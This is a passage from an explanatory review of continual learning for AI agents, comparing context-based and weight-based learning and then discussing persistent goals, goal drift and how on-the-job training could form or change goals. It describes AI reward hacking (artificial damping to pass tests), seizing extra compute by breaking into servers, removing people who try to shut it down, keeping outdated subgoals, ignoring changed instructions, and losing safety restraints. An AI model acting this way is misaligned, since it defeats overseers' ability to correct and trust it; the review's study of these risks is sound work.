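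The reward problem is harder when a model trains on a single project. A user's decision to keep an edit is weak evidence that the agent has understood a theorem, and a simulation can run smoothly for the wrong reasons. For example, the agent might learn to add artificial damping that keeps the density positive but makes the physics wrong. Because an update can damage other abilities, each one needs testing, which could take longer than the training. Separate weights for each project also cost more to run, because a company normally serves many customers at once from one set. Chan adds that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI assume that the model doesn't change, so a developer would have to keep testing it.

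### Three ways to store the new skill

The laboratory could make lasting changes to the agent, give it an adapter for this project only, or have it train a separate specialist model. The choice affects how far damage can spread and whether any new goal could outlast the project.

Updating the weights stores a new skill in the same network that plans the work, writes the code and interprets the instructions. The agent can then use the theorem about smooth walls without first having to realise that it should look something up, which Xu and colleagues see as the advantage of a learned lesson over a diary. But a harmful update also affects all of the agent's work. The laboratory can restore an earlier copy of the weights, but the agent then loses every good lesson it has learned since that copy was saved.

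Removing a temporary adapter restores the original model exactly. *From History to State* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate adapter for each family of tasks, such as one kind of household chore in a simulated home. Qwen3-4B completed 56.7 percent of chores in unseen test cases with adapters trained by imitation, and further reinforcement learning raised this to 81.3 percent. The system loads only the adapter for the current task, so the skills don't interfere with one another.

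That protection depends on keeping the other adapters switched off. In one of O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, each new fact had its own adapter, but all the adapters stayed active. The model retained no more than when the researchers merged every update into its weights. Xie and colleagues' approach also needs successful demonstrations and hand-written or AI-generated rules for tracking progress. The plasma agent would have to produce its first successful redesign before it had a comparable demonstration to train on.

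The agent could instead train a specialist model, much as GPT-5.6 Sol trained Luna, and call it as a tool, leaving its own weights unchanged. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a related system for hard problems with a computable score. During the search, the system trains a small model to suggest what to change next, while a larger frozen model writes each full solution. This takes less compute than training the large model, and it concentrates the learning on strategy. If the small model also had to write the programs, a good idea would look bad whenever the code was badly written.

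The agent still has to decide when to consult its specialist and how to use the answer. It can run a suggested method and check whether the density stays positive. But if only the specialist has learned the mathematics, the agent may not recognise that a new opening in the wall is a reason to consult it again.

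## Context against weights in direct comparisons

The laboratory could keep the plasma agent's experience in its context, train it into the weights, or do both. Published results for each option rarely help the laboratory choose, because the experiments use different models, tasks and amounts of experience. A fair comparison gives copies of one agent the same tasks in the same order and changes only where the lessons are stored.

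### The same experience in two places

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) directly compares context with weights, using Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, without extended reasoning. The agent had 109 tasks across four environments: fixing 22 bugs in the Python library xarray, doing 21 file-handling jobs in a set of simulated apps, taking 22 measurements in a simulated laboratory and repairing 44 faulty queries to a financial database. It worked through each environment's tasks one after another, in five random orders.

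The agent began each task with 16 attempts, and only these counted towards its score. It then learned from these and at least 16 more attempts before moving on. The score therefore measures what the agent carried over from earlier tasks and excludes practice on the task itself. After each attempt the agent got a grade and brief feedback, such as how many tests had passed, but it never saw anyone else's solution.

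The researchers tested learning from context by giving the model the full text of earlier attempts, up to about 76,000 tokens, with no summaries or search. Asawa and colleagues had found on Continual Learning Bench that unprocessed history in context can beat dedicated memory systems. The researchers tested learning in weights by training an adapter with either GRPO, which reinforces attempts that score above their group's average, or self-distillation, in which a copy of the model given the feedback teaches a copy without it.

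| What changed | xarray bugs | File jobs | Measurements | Database queries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (stateless baseline) | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weights, by self-distillation | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| Weights, by GRPO | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context, with the best policy | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

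Context alone added 20.6 percentage points to the baseline, and GRPO alone added 8.2. Adding GRPO to the best context policy gained another 2.2 points, but this gain is much less certain. Across the five task orders, the difference ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 6.7, and success on the file jobs fell.

The best policy kept only successful attempts and stopped adding them once the space was full. GRPO helped more when the policy also kept failures, raising the average from 43.5 to 49.8 percent, with a gain in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. But leaving out the failures gave nearly the same result, 49.4 percent, without any training.

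The choice of attempts may matter because models make little use of the rewards shown with them. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) showed six models their past attempts with the reward for each. Flipping, randomising or removing the rewards made almost no difference to how much the models improved. If marking an attempt as a failure has so little effect, the harness may have to remove failed attempts. The plasma agent might likewise copy a bad method from its notebook even though it is recorded there as a failure. But removing failures isn't always best. On the xarray bugs, where successes were rare, the agent did better with failed attempts in its context.

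### Fewer lookups and fewer checks

Kwon and colleagues also found that shuffled or corrupted attempts helped as much as real ones, which suggests that their models weren't learning from the content of the attempts. The agents that Mirtaheri and colleagues studied seem to have learned more. With their history in context, they almost stopped looking up how the apps worked, searched the xarray code less, and surveyed the simulated laboratory less often. They still succeeded more often, so the history very likely supplied some of the information they would otherwise have looked up.

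Saving steps was especially valuable in this experiment. An agent had at most 40 turns to fix an xarray bug, instead of the test's standard 250, and many of the baseline's attempts ran out. Putting history in the context substantially reduced the number of unfinished attempts in every environment. An agent with three weeks would gain less from finishing quickly.

The agent also began to skip steps it still needed. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted a repaired query without running any query first. In one app task, it had to split a $119 electricity bill equally between a user and three roommates. In the attempt the researchers describe, the agent with history asked each roommate for $31.25 and finished immediately. After GRPO training, an agent with history divided 119 by four, asked for $29.75 each and read the three requests back before finishing. The first agent passed in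 10 of 16 attempts and the second in all 16.

Agents trained with GRPO still made few lookups, but they inspected their results more often and retested code after editing it. On the database tasks, their use of trial queries fell at first and then recovered. GRPO scores each attempt on the current task, so it can make a shortcut less likely if it fails there, even when the history encourages it. Self-distillation did not consistently restore these checks. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that the teacher may take the same shortcuts because it also learns from its context.

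The extra checks may not explain the higher scores. All 16 attempts at the electricity bill passed after GRPO training, but only seven read the data back. On one database task, an agent with history and GRPO ran a trial query every time and passed twice in 16 attempts. An agent with history and self-distillation never ran one and passed six times. Mirtaheri and colleagues propose testing whether checks help by requiring or suppressing them.

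Two weeks of notes about walls could lead the plasma agent to skip testing the next one. Reward training might correct that habit without teaching the agent any new mathematics. A harness that rejects any design the agent hasn't tested might correct it more easily.

The adapter stored something that the history lacked. After one run, the researchers retested an agent on the xarray bugs it had practised. It solved 43.8 percent with both its history and its adapter, 32.1 percent with only the adapter and 23.6 percent with only the history. The history fell short partly because, under that policy, it was full after about four of the 22 bugs, while GRPO could keep learning from the rest.

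### Different kinds of change

Whether a lesson is better stored in the context or the weights may depend on what has changed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested this by giving Qwen3-8B several sequences of tasks. In the first, the model received 500 examples each of tool use, finance and biology, in that order. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the prompt, improved accuracy on the finance questions by almost 40 percent, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Only self-distillation finished with all three scores at or above their starting values.

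This kind of forgetting is easier to avoid in prompts than in weights. The experiment carried a single prompt from stage to stage, but a lab could save the finance prompt and reload it for finance questions. Each field also required its own answer format, and answers in the wrong format scored zero, so some of the apparent forgetting may be formatting errors.

The second sequence used facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. GEPA did best on the changed facts, scoring 0.18 out of 1 on the first batch and 0.24 on the third. Over the same period, its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation lowered the score on unchanged facts further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. Its teacher in this experiment was the model from the previous stage, which still had the outdated facts.

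GRPO had the best balance, improving on the changed facts by an average of 1.6 percentage points, and by 6.2 on the second batch, without a matching loss on the unchanged ones. But each batch had only 50 test facts, so 6.2 points is about three facts. The researchers later gave partial credit for nearly correct answers and removed edits that only changed formatting, and most of the damage to unchanged facts disappeared. In this version, GRPO and a method that learns by comparing pairs of the model's own answers both scored about 0.22 on the last batch, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. Reward training still looks best for changed facts, but by a small margin.

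GRPO did badly when the rewards were noisy. In the third sequence, the model read a company's annual report and predicted whether its shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on one year of reports at a time, from 2015 to 2020. GRPO and both prompt-based methods became worse at predicting later years, whereas self-distillation's accuracy rose from roughly 50 percent to about 62 percent. A correct guess about a share price is often luck, and GRPO reinforces lucky answers along with good ones. The success of self-distillation may be partly luck too. The last test on a future year could use only the 50 reports held back from 2020. An accuracy of 62 percent is 31 correct answers, and random guessing would do at least that well about 6 percent of the time.

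The experiment also included two methods that compress context into a trained component or temporary weight changes, but neither added much ability to learn new tasks. Cartridges, which trains a compact store of keys and values, stayed at 55 to 58 percent on the share predictions but averaged 0.8 points below the untrained model on changed facts. In-place TTT discards its weight changes after every input, so it had little chance of building up a skill.

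In the last sequence, each step depended on what the agent had just done. For example, it had to create an email label, rename it and then apply it to a message. A playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 percent. Training the 8-billion-weight model on successful runs raised its success from zero to 40.0 percent, though it completed only 6.7 percent of ten-step chains. These results don't show which approach is better, because the models differed and the smaller one learned from a stronger model's solutions, which the plasma agent can't do because it has no stronger model to copy.

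### Generalising from new material

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared what a model can infer from material in its context with what it can infer after being trained on the same material. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and tested whether it could infer that glon are less dangerous than femp. In a similar test, the material named fictional celebrities and then described them, and the questions gave the description and asked for the name. The model was almost always right with the material in its context and almost always wrong after ordinary training on it.

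Better training data removed most of this disadvantage. The researchers had a model read the material in context and write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, then trained on these along with the original material. The trained model often matched or beat the model that had the material in its context. This fits O'Neill and colleagues' finding that varied examples make it easier for a model to use a fact it was trained on. Like self-distillation, though, this method depends on what a model can work out by reading.

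One of the tests used an invented procedure, which is closer to a new skill. "Derivatoids" are transformations that look like derivatives from calculus but follow different rules. The expression bˣ becomes xᵇ, and sin becomes a made-up function called meep. For a product of u and v, whose transformed versions are du and dv, the rule is

u × v → v × u + du × dv

The model had to transform combinations of functions, for example turning 35ˣ × sin(x) into sin(x) × 35ˣ + x³⁵ × meep(x), after seeing examples of other combinations. With few examples, it generally did better when they were in its context than when it was trained on them. More examples steadily improved its results after training but hardly affected its results from context.

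The model did about as well on new combinations as on those it had seen, which is relevant to Xu and colleagues' theorem about new combinations. But the score measured how much an answer's text overlapped with the correct formula, so an answer with one wrong exponent could score well. The procedure also consists of a few separate rules, whereas Byrnes's objection concerns concepts that build on one another.

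Model size affected the comparison. A version of Gemini 1.5 Flash with 8 billion weights did worse on some tests of logical inference when it learned from context than after ordinary training. Most of the other direct comparisons used models of about that size or smaller, so they may underestimate what a leading model can learn from its context.

### A clear win for weight updates

In *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), updating the weights worked much better than keeping feedback in context. Qwen3-8B had to follow a set of rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them, changing its approach after each failure. The test used 100 such scenarios, in five groups of 20. Without learning, Qwen3-8B resisted 27.2 percent of the time. By the end of the sequence, it resisted 24.1 percent of the time with past feedback in its context and 75.2 percent with weights updated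 by self-distillation. On scenarios it had not yet seen, it resisted 28.3 percent of the time with feedback in context and 61.2 percent with updated weights.

The version that learned from context had a weak memory. It kept at most 20,000 tokens, about a quarter of what Mirtaheri and colleagues allowed. It recorded the attacks, verdicts and feedback but not the model's own replies, so the model could not copy a reply that had worked.

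A better memory might have narrowed the gap, but the task also differed from learning new information because the rules were already in the context. The model needed a stable habit of following them under pressure, and more text reminding it to do so didn't help. Weight training may be particularly good at changing habits like this. The checks that returned after GRPO training are another possible example.

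Self-distillation performed best in Fallah and colleagues' experiment but fell below the baseline in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment, although both used versions of the same algorithm. Fallah and colleagues reused each attempt for up to 50 updates, while Mirtaheri and colleagues made three updates per task and did not reuse old attempts. The tasks also differed, so neither result shows how well self-distillation works in general.

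### Changing both together

A better harness can also reveal abilities the model already has. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) alternated between training a small model and searching for better harness code. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, improving the harness alone matched the best result from training alone, with far fewer attempts. On competition mathematics, improving the harness achieved almost nothing until after a small weight update.

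Alternating between changing the context and changing the weights beat changing only one by 7.7 to 24.4 percentage points. These figures use each method's best score on the test questions, so all the methods look somewhat better than they would on new questions. The models had only 2 or 4 billion weights, so they probably had more basic mathematical skill left to gain than a leading model would.

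Keeping some lessons in text may also protect a model's ability to learn later ones. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on fact-checking, then on predicting program output, then on physics. On the second task, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy only from 18.5 to 21.1 percent. When the researchers also kept improving the prompts, accuracy reached 39.8 percent.

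In another test, the model was trained first on mathematics and then on fact-checking. With reinforcement learning alone, its fact-checking accuracy dropped to about zero within 40 training steps and stayed there. A model trained with evolving prompts learned fact-checking almost as well as one that had skipped the mathematics. The prompts held some of the task-specific lessons, so the weights changed less. For the plasma laboratory, this is a separate danger from forgetting, because an agent trained every night might keep its old lessons and still become unable to learn new ones.

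### How far the results apply to the plasma project

The tasks in these comparisons are much more alike than the obstacles in a research project. Mirtaheri and colleagues' 21 file jobs came from seven templates, each with three variants, so a successful attempt at one task could almost completely solve a later one. All 22 laboratory tasks involved measuring either a temperature or a melting point. The attempts were also short. At the pace Zhu and colleagues recorded for coding agents, the plasma agent would use up 40 turns in about 20 minutes.

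As in the tests of notes and skill files, most of the tasks required knowledge of local structure, such as where a program keeps a function or which command controls an app, rather than new concepts. Context suits such knowledge because the agent can often copy the missing piece from an earlier attempt. Its large advantage on these tasks is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent can learn a new field by reading.

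The small extra gain from GRPO is equally weak evidence about whether weeks of original work need weight updates. GRPO had a reliable grader and 32 attempts at each task, and it reinforced abilities that the model already showed in some of those attempts. If the plasma agent doesn't understand the new mathematics, it may not produce any good attempts for training to reinforce. On the other hand, the longest sequence in the main experiment had only 44 tasks, and training over a much longer project might achieve more.

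| Kind of obstacle | Method that did best | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar structure of one environment | History in context, with a small gain from adding GRPO | Mirtaheri and colleagues |
| Several familiar fields in turn | Self-distillation | *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* |
| Facts that have changed | GRPO, by a small margin | *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* |
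| Weak patterns in noisy data | Self-distillation, possibly by chance | *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* |
| A small invented procedure, with few examples | Context | Lampinen and colleagues |
| Following known rules under pressure | Self-distillation | Fallah and colleagues |
| Competition mathematics, with a very small model | Alternating weight and harness changes | Kim and colleagues |
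| A new field whose concepts build on one another | Empty: not tested | None |
| A redesign in the third week of a project | Empty: not tested | None |

The two mathematical rows are the closest to the plasma agent's problem. Context was enough for a few invented rules, but on the competition problems a better harness could help only after a weight update. The four papers may resemble the first case if their new rules are simple to apply, and the second if applying them takes long chains of reasoning that the model cannot yet manage.

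## Whether getting past obstacles already requires a persistent goal

When the standard method fails in the third week, the plasma agent has to find another way to simulate the same device. If it moved on to an easier problem after every setback, it would never finish. In 2023, Nate Soares argued that returning to the same target after each setback is already a form of wanting, so an AI that could finish long projects without wanting anything would be close to a contradiction. His critics accept that long projects need this persistence, but doubt that this kind of persistence makes an AI dangerous.

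### What Soares means by wanting

Nobody can write a complete plan for a long project in advance, because the right next step depends on results that don't exist yet. If the plasma project had 20 tests with three possible outcomes each, a full plan would need about 3.5 billion branches, and some outcomes would require ideas the planner had not yet had. A system that succeeds anyway has to deal with surprises as they arise and then resume working towards its target. If it switched to a different target after each obstacle, it would rarely reach the original one.

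Soares says an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome "across a wide array of starting setups and despite a wide variety of obstacles". He makes no claim about feelings or inner states. In an example he borrows from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples. This kind of wanting comes in degrees, and even a chess program has some, since it steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays.

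The danger comes from a second claim, for which Soares says he gives even less argument. The target that a capable system keeps returning to need not be the one its developers trained it on or asked for. Early humans behaved as though they were trying to pass on their genes, but they wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. The difference became obvious when people invented birth control. An AI could likewise come out of training with a mix of aims that had only coincided with the intended one. By the time anyone noticed, it might be very good at removing obstacles, and those would include the people trying to shut it down.

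The first claim is nearly true by definition, and Soares himself says it feels almost tautological. The second is a prediction about what training produces. If the plasma agent recovers from its failed method, that confirms the first claim but provides almost no evidence about the second.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that language models already fit the definition. When someone asks a model how to achieve X, it suggests ways around obstacles, and with the right tools it can often carry them out. But if someone then asks for Y, it pursues Y. Christiano thought the important test was whether a system would keep steering towards X even after being asked for Y. Arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants, and people can control what it wants if that changes with the prompt. In his view, Soares's argument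 moved between two meanings of "want".

Soares's definition covers task goals, while Christiano thought the risk arguments needed persistent ones. Christiano still thought a powerful AI trained to earn high reward in many settings might come to want reward, or something that usually goes with it. But he attributed this to training and general competence, and saw no special link with long tasks. To make the claim testable, he asked which tasks an AI could not do until it wanted things.

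Another participant, who broadly shared Soares's view, gave the main reply. This participant agreed that an AI that wants whatever its prompt tells it to want would be very safe, but argued that it would still want something. The definition of wanting should leave open whether people can see and control what the AI wants. The participant also doubted that wants would stay so easy to control if developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning.

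This saves Soares's first claim by weakening it. Both sides can now agree that long projects need persistence and that a prompt can direct it, at least in the models of the time. They still disagree about whether prompts will direct it in more capable systems, and they can't settle that by defining "wanting".

One commenter suggested a way to finish long projects without giving the model any long-term aim. A person reviews each hour of work on a six-month project and rates how much it seems to help. A model trained on those ratings might aim only for a good rating in the current hour, while the reviewer looks after the long-term plan. Soares had already objected to similar schemes in an earlier comment, arguing that if nobody can understand the actions a model suggests, people have to trust the reasoning behind them even when the model only gives advice. That is a good reason to worry about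 the advice, but it doesn't show that the model has a six-month goal. In Soares's sense of "want", the model and reviewer together want the project finished.

### Which obstacles an agent will try to remove

A system can be very good at removing one kind of obstacle while ignoring another. A commenter arguing against Soares gave the example of a chess program, which can get past almost anything its opponent does on the board but does nothing to stop someone from tipping the board over.

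In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue, Jeremy Gillen and mattmacdermott discuss whether the same could be true of an AI researcher. A capable AI might have a single fixed goal in every context, or it might be able to pursue many goals well, with the context determining which one it pursues, if any. In mattmacdermott's view, high ability implies only the second. To complete a six-month machine learning project, an AI would have to set objectives, test ideas and revise its plans. It might do all of that on the computers it was given and see no reason to break into a server for more computing power, even if it knew how.

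Gillen replied that research relies on noticing missing knowledge, getting it, and using it to plan, and that this habit is hard to confine. An AI capable of new research must have learned the habit in thousands of settings, Gillen argued, so it would be strange if the AI failed to apply it to the rest of what it knows. Gillen also claimed that any new six-month project would have more than ten parts that were less like the AI's training data than the steps needed to get extra processors. The other writer replied that this claim needed more thought, and neither could say precisely how to measure similarity to the training data.

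The plasma agent would have the habit that Gillen describes. If it can learn a new branch of mathematics because its method failed, it can probably also work out how to get more computer time. It is less clear whether it would use forbidden means, because developers also train models to respect limits. An agent that broke into a server to finish the plasma program might have no further aim once the program worked. Gillen's argument is about the range of means an agent will use, and a wide range can be dangerous even if the agent's goal ends with the task. Gillen also claims that capable AIs will have long-term goals that stay the same across contexts, but that doesn't follow from the range of means alone.

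### Where an agent with frozen weights keeps its aim

Because its weights are frozen, the plasma agent has to get its aim for the project from the context window in each new session, by reading the laboratory's instructions and its own notes. If the laboratory replaces the instruction on Thursday night with one to write a user manual, and updates the notes to match, the agent should start on the manual the next morning.

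OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, lets the user set a goal and keeps working until it judges the goal complete or uses up its token budget, as Willison (2026) explains in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*. The harness keeps the agent going mainly by inserting a prompt at the end of each turn. The goal remains after the user closes the program or restarts the computer, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Goal Mode*. The model can read the goal, create one if none exists and update its status, but it cannot pause or clear it. The user can do both and can also edit the goal's text, according to OpenAI's *Codex app commands*.

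Codex wants the outcome, in Soares's sense, while that loop is running. The goal survives a reboot, but it is still a task goal because the user can delete it by pressing a button.

Some of an agent's aims may be harder to remove, even with frozen weights. A model may have acquired a persistent goal in its original training, and freezing the weights would preserve that goal in every session. An aim can also persist through text the agent writes for its later sessions. Suppose that on day 16 the plasma agent needs long simulations to check its redesign, so it writes "get more processor time" at the top of its notebook. A later compaction drops the reason. By day 19 the redesign has passed its tests, but the agent reads the line in its next session and keeps asking for processors.

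Researchers call this intrinsification, meaning that a system adopts a step towards its goal as a goal in itself. Here the laboratory can fix the problem by deleting one line, if somebody reads the notebook and recognises that the line is out of date. That is much harder if the notes run to thousands of pages, or if the only copy of the subgoal is in an encrypted summary. If the laboratory reuses the notebook for its next project, the line carries over. If an agent then kept collecting processors regardless of its new instructions, it would have a persistent goal, even though its weights had never changed.

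### When an assigned goal fades

An aim held in context can also be too weak to last. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Technical Report*, later published as *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, using four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each managed a simulated investment fund with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The available stocks forced it to choose between the two. It then received news articles and emails that encouraged the other goal but never directly ordered it to switch.

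The researchers compared each run with a baseline run that had no such pressure. If φ_b is the share of the available money that the agent put into the right stocks in the baseline run and φ_e is the share under pressure, then

goal drift = φ_b − φ_e

with any negative result counted as zero. An agent whose share falls from 80 to 60 percent has a drift of 0.2. The scores are averages over 20 pairs of runs.

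When agents were told simply to maximise profit, average drift after 30 trading quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 across the models. At 0.93, an agent put at most 7 percent of its money into the profitable stocks. With emissions as the goal, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Some of the drift may have been reasonable judgement, since a fund manager told to maximise profit might still listen to the fund's investors. When the instructions also said that profit was the only goal and to ignore emissions completely, drift nearly disappeared.

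Clear instructions were not always enough when the agent had to change course. In a second experiment, the long-term goal was low emissions, but the agent first had to grow the fund by maximising profit, then notice when the fund was large enough and switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better. Its drift score for purchases never rose above zero in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell a few of its old stocks.

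All four models were worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones. The plasma agent could make a similar mistake by using the replacement method in all its new code but leaving the old method in the functions it had already written.

Arike and colleagues tested whether the agents drifted because the instruction had become too distant. They replaced the profit phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token, and drift was much lower in nearly every case. They then restored the user's messages but replaced all the agent's replies with the same meaningless sentence. The more of these replies the context contained, the more the agents drifted, apparently because they copied the pattern. This evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant. But it fits the finding by Sinha and colleagues that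 errors in a model's history make further errors more likely.

The third explanation was that some models are better at reminding themselves of the long-term goal while they pursue the temporary one. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a profit phase written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted in its purchases when it continued one written by GPT-4o mini. Most of these differences were not statistically significant either, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did much better than GPT-4o mini whichever model had written the profit phase.

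After drifting, an agent could seem to have a new goal. At the end of the hardest runs, the researchers asked each model what its goal was. GPT-4o mini usually named a goal close to the competing one, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. Since the weights had not changed, GPT-4o mini's new answer must have come from its context.

### Newer models under pressure

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and an even more explicit instruction. Over 30 quarters of pressure, all the newer models showed essentially no drift, but GPT-4o mini still drifted. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, with its whole history in their context, several continued in the wrong direction.

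In another test, a model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers edited its original instructions to make low emissions the goal. This is close to Christiano's test because it measures whether a model keeps pursuing X once its instructions are to pursue Y.

| Model | Returned to the right goal after taking over from GPT-4o mini | Switched when its instructions changed |
|---|---|---|
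| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Partly | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Partly | Mostly |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning also failed to switch to the new goal. So changing the prompt does not always change the goal, at least when the context is full of work towards the old one. The cause may be less worrying than a hidden aim, because Menon and colleagues edited the original instructions without announcing the change in the conversation, and a model could easily have missed it. They could not tell whether the models had overlooked the new goal or chosen to ignore it. Announcing the change and starting a fresh session without the old history would probably help, but the experiment did not test this.

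GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini are the most informative cases. They kept to their goal under pressure and returned to it after another agent's mistakes, but dropped it as soon as their instructions changed. This is the combination Christiano described. Their behavior shows that a model can persist at a task without being attached to the goal, although the task was simple and lasted at most a few dozen steps.

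The results also depended on the setting. Menon and colleagues ran similar tests in a simulated emergency room, where the agent was told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while patient deaths and messages from the hospital's administrators pressured it to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models returned to the assigned goal after taking over from GPT-4o mini, and only Qwen3-235B still drifted a lot. The researchers think this may be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

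### Values that outlast an instruction

Some drift seems to come from the weights. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule in an instruction file and then 12 programming requests in a row. In one version, the rule was to favour speed by reusing an earlier login check, but the code contained comments in favour of the safer practice of checking again before each sensitive operation. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking the rule in all ten runs. The model drifted far less when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed.

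GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy and away from hard-coded passwords, and moved little in the opposite direction. Grok Code Fast 1 instead abandoned privacy when told in comments that the full data would be more useful. The agents may sometimes have been right to obey the comments, since some comments looked like urgent orders from auditors or lawyers. But that would not explain why similar pressure worked so much better in one direction than the other, or why the models differed. The most likely explanation is that training had given each model preferences that it brought to every task.

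Such preferences are persistent in a simple sense, because they remain after the instructions change and the session ends. But the agents did not acquire them by overcoming obstacles, and a preference for secure code is very different from a plan to bring about a particular outcome. The drift also grew as the comments accumulated, so the preference was not enough to override the rule without the context.

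Developers have good reason to reduce drift, because an agent that drifts from its goal in the second week cannot finish a three-week project. But Menon and colleagues point out that current agents' inability to hold a goal for long also limits how far they could carry out a deception, and that agents that resist drift may be harder to correct. How serious these risks are depends on whether the agents still switch goals when someone with authority changes their instructions, so developers need to measure both drift and goal switching.

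The plasma agent needs to keep returning to the laboratory's task until the program works or the laboratory changes its mind. This need alone does not imply a goal that would persist after the laboratory changed its mind. Such a goal would have to come from somewhere else, such as the model's original training, notes carried over from earlier projects, or further training while the agent works.

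## How learning on the job could form or change goals

Suppose the laboratory trains the plasma agent every night on that day's work. By the third week, the agent runs on weights that nobody had tested when the project began. It also keeps a notebook of its conclusions, which other copies of the agent may read. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in a 2026 sequence on the forum LessWrong, describes three ways such an agent could end up with goals its developer never chose. Training could reinforce goals that help with the job, the agent could change its goals by reflecting on them, or goals could spread from one copy to another.

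### Training on success at the job

Before releasing a model, its developer chooses what it trains on, and can remove tasks that reward cheating or add examples of good conduct. When an agent trains on its own work, both the data and the measure of success come from the job. The essay compares this to how jobs change people. Those who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulating others.

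In the plasma project, simulations finish sooner with more processors, so the agent tends to do best on days when it asks for more. Nightly training then makes it ask more often, and eventually it may ask for processors it doesn't need. This habit would become a persistent goal only if the agent also planned ways of getting processors, worked around refusals and kept seeking processors in the laboratory's next project. That is the least certain step, because training can reinforce a habit without producing anything that guides the agent's plans.

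What training favours depends on when the laboratory gives rewards. Daily scores, like the hourly reviews one of Soares's commenters suggested, give no credit for a manoeuvre whose benefits come weeks later. If the laboratory scores only the finished program, training favours whatever helped over the whole three weeks. A laboratory that wants its agent to plan better over long periods has a good reason to score it this way.

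Experiments show that training a model for one task can change its behaviour on others. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code and found that they also behaved badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) points out that this training used bad examples on purpose. But *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safety behaviour, and that rewards a model can exploit may lead to deception and broader misalignment. If the plasma agent learned to pass its tests by adding artificial damping, it might learn to cheat on other tests too.

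Elcock and colleagues' own experiment comes closest to measuring goals before and after training. They trained four small models on mathematics and programming, and tested 15 aspects of their behaviour, including whether a model accepted correction or shutdown and whether it preferred outcomes that gave it more power or kept it running. Training by imitation moved the scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points, and reinforcement learning moved them by 1.53. In a statistical test with a margin of five points, 18 of the 60 combinations of model and measure counted as shifted after imitation, and three after reinforcement learning.

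Under imitation, results improved about as often as they got worse, so they do not suggest that training for a job steadily increases models' preference for power. But the experiment provides little evidence about training on weeks of work. The tasks were short exercises with checkable answers, where having extra resources or staying in operation longer would not have helped. The tests also measured the models' stated preferences, not their behavior on a long project.

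Shao and colleagues found more consistent declines in safety. In one system, models trained on programming problems they had written themselves, and all of the models became less safe. In the two models tracked over 200 training steps, safety declined gradually. Some of the models had not yet had the usual training as assistants, so they had less safety training to lose. But an agent that operated a computer also became less safe after training on tasks chosen to address its failures. It carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and stopped avoiding phishing websites.

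The two studies used different models, tasks and training methods, so they can't tell us how much damage nightly training would do to the plasma agent. But they show that training can do damage by removing a restraint rather than by adding a goal. Neither study tested whether weeks of training on one project produced a goal that carried over to the next.

### Reflection that merges aims

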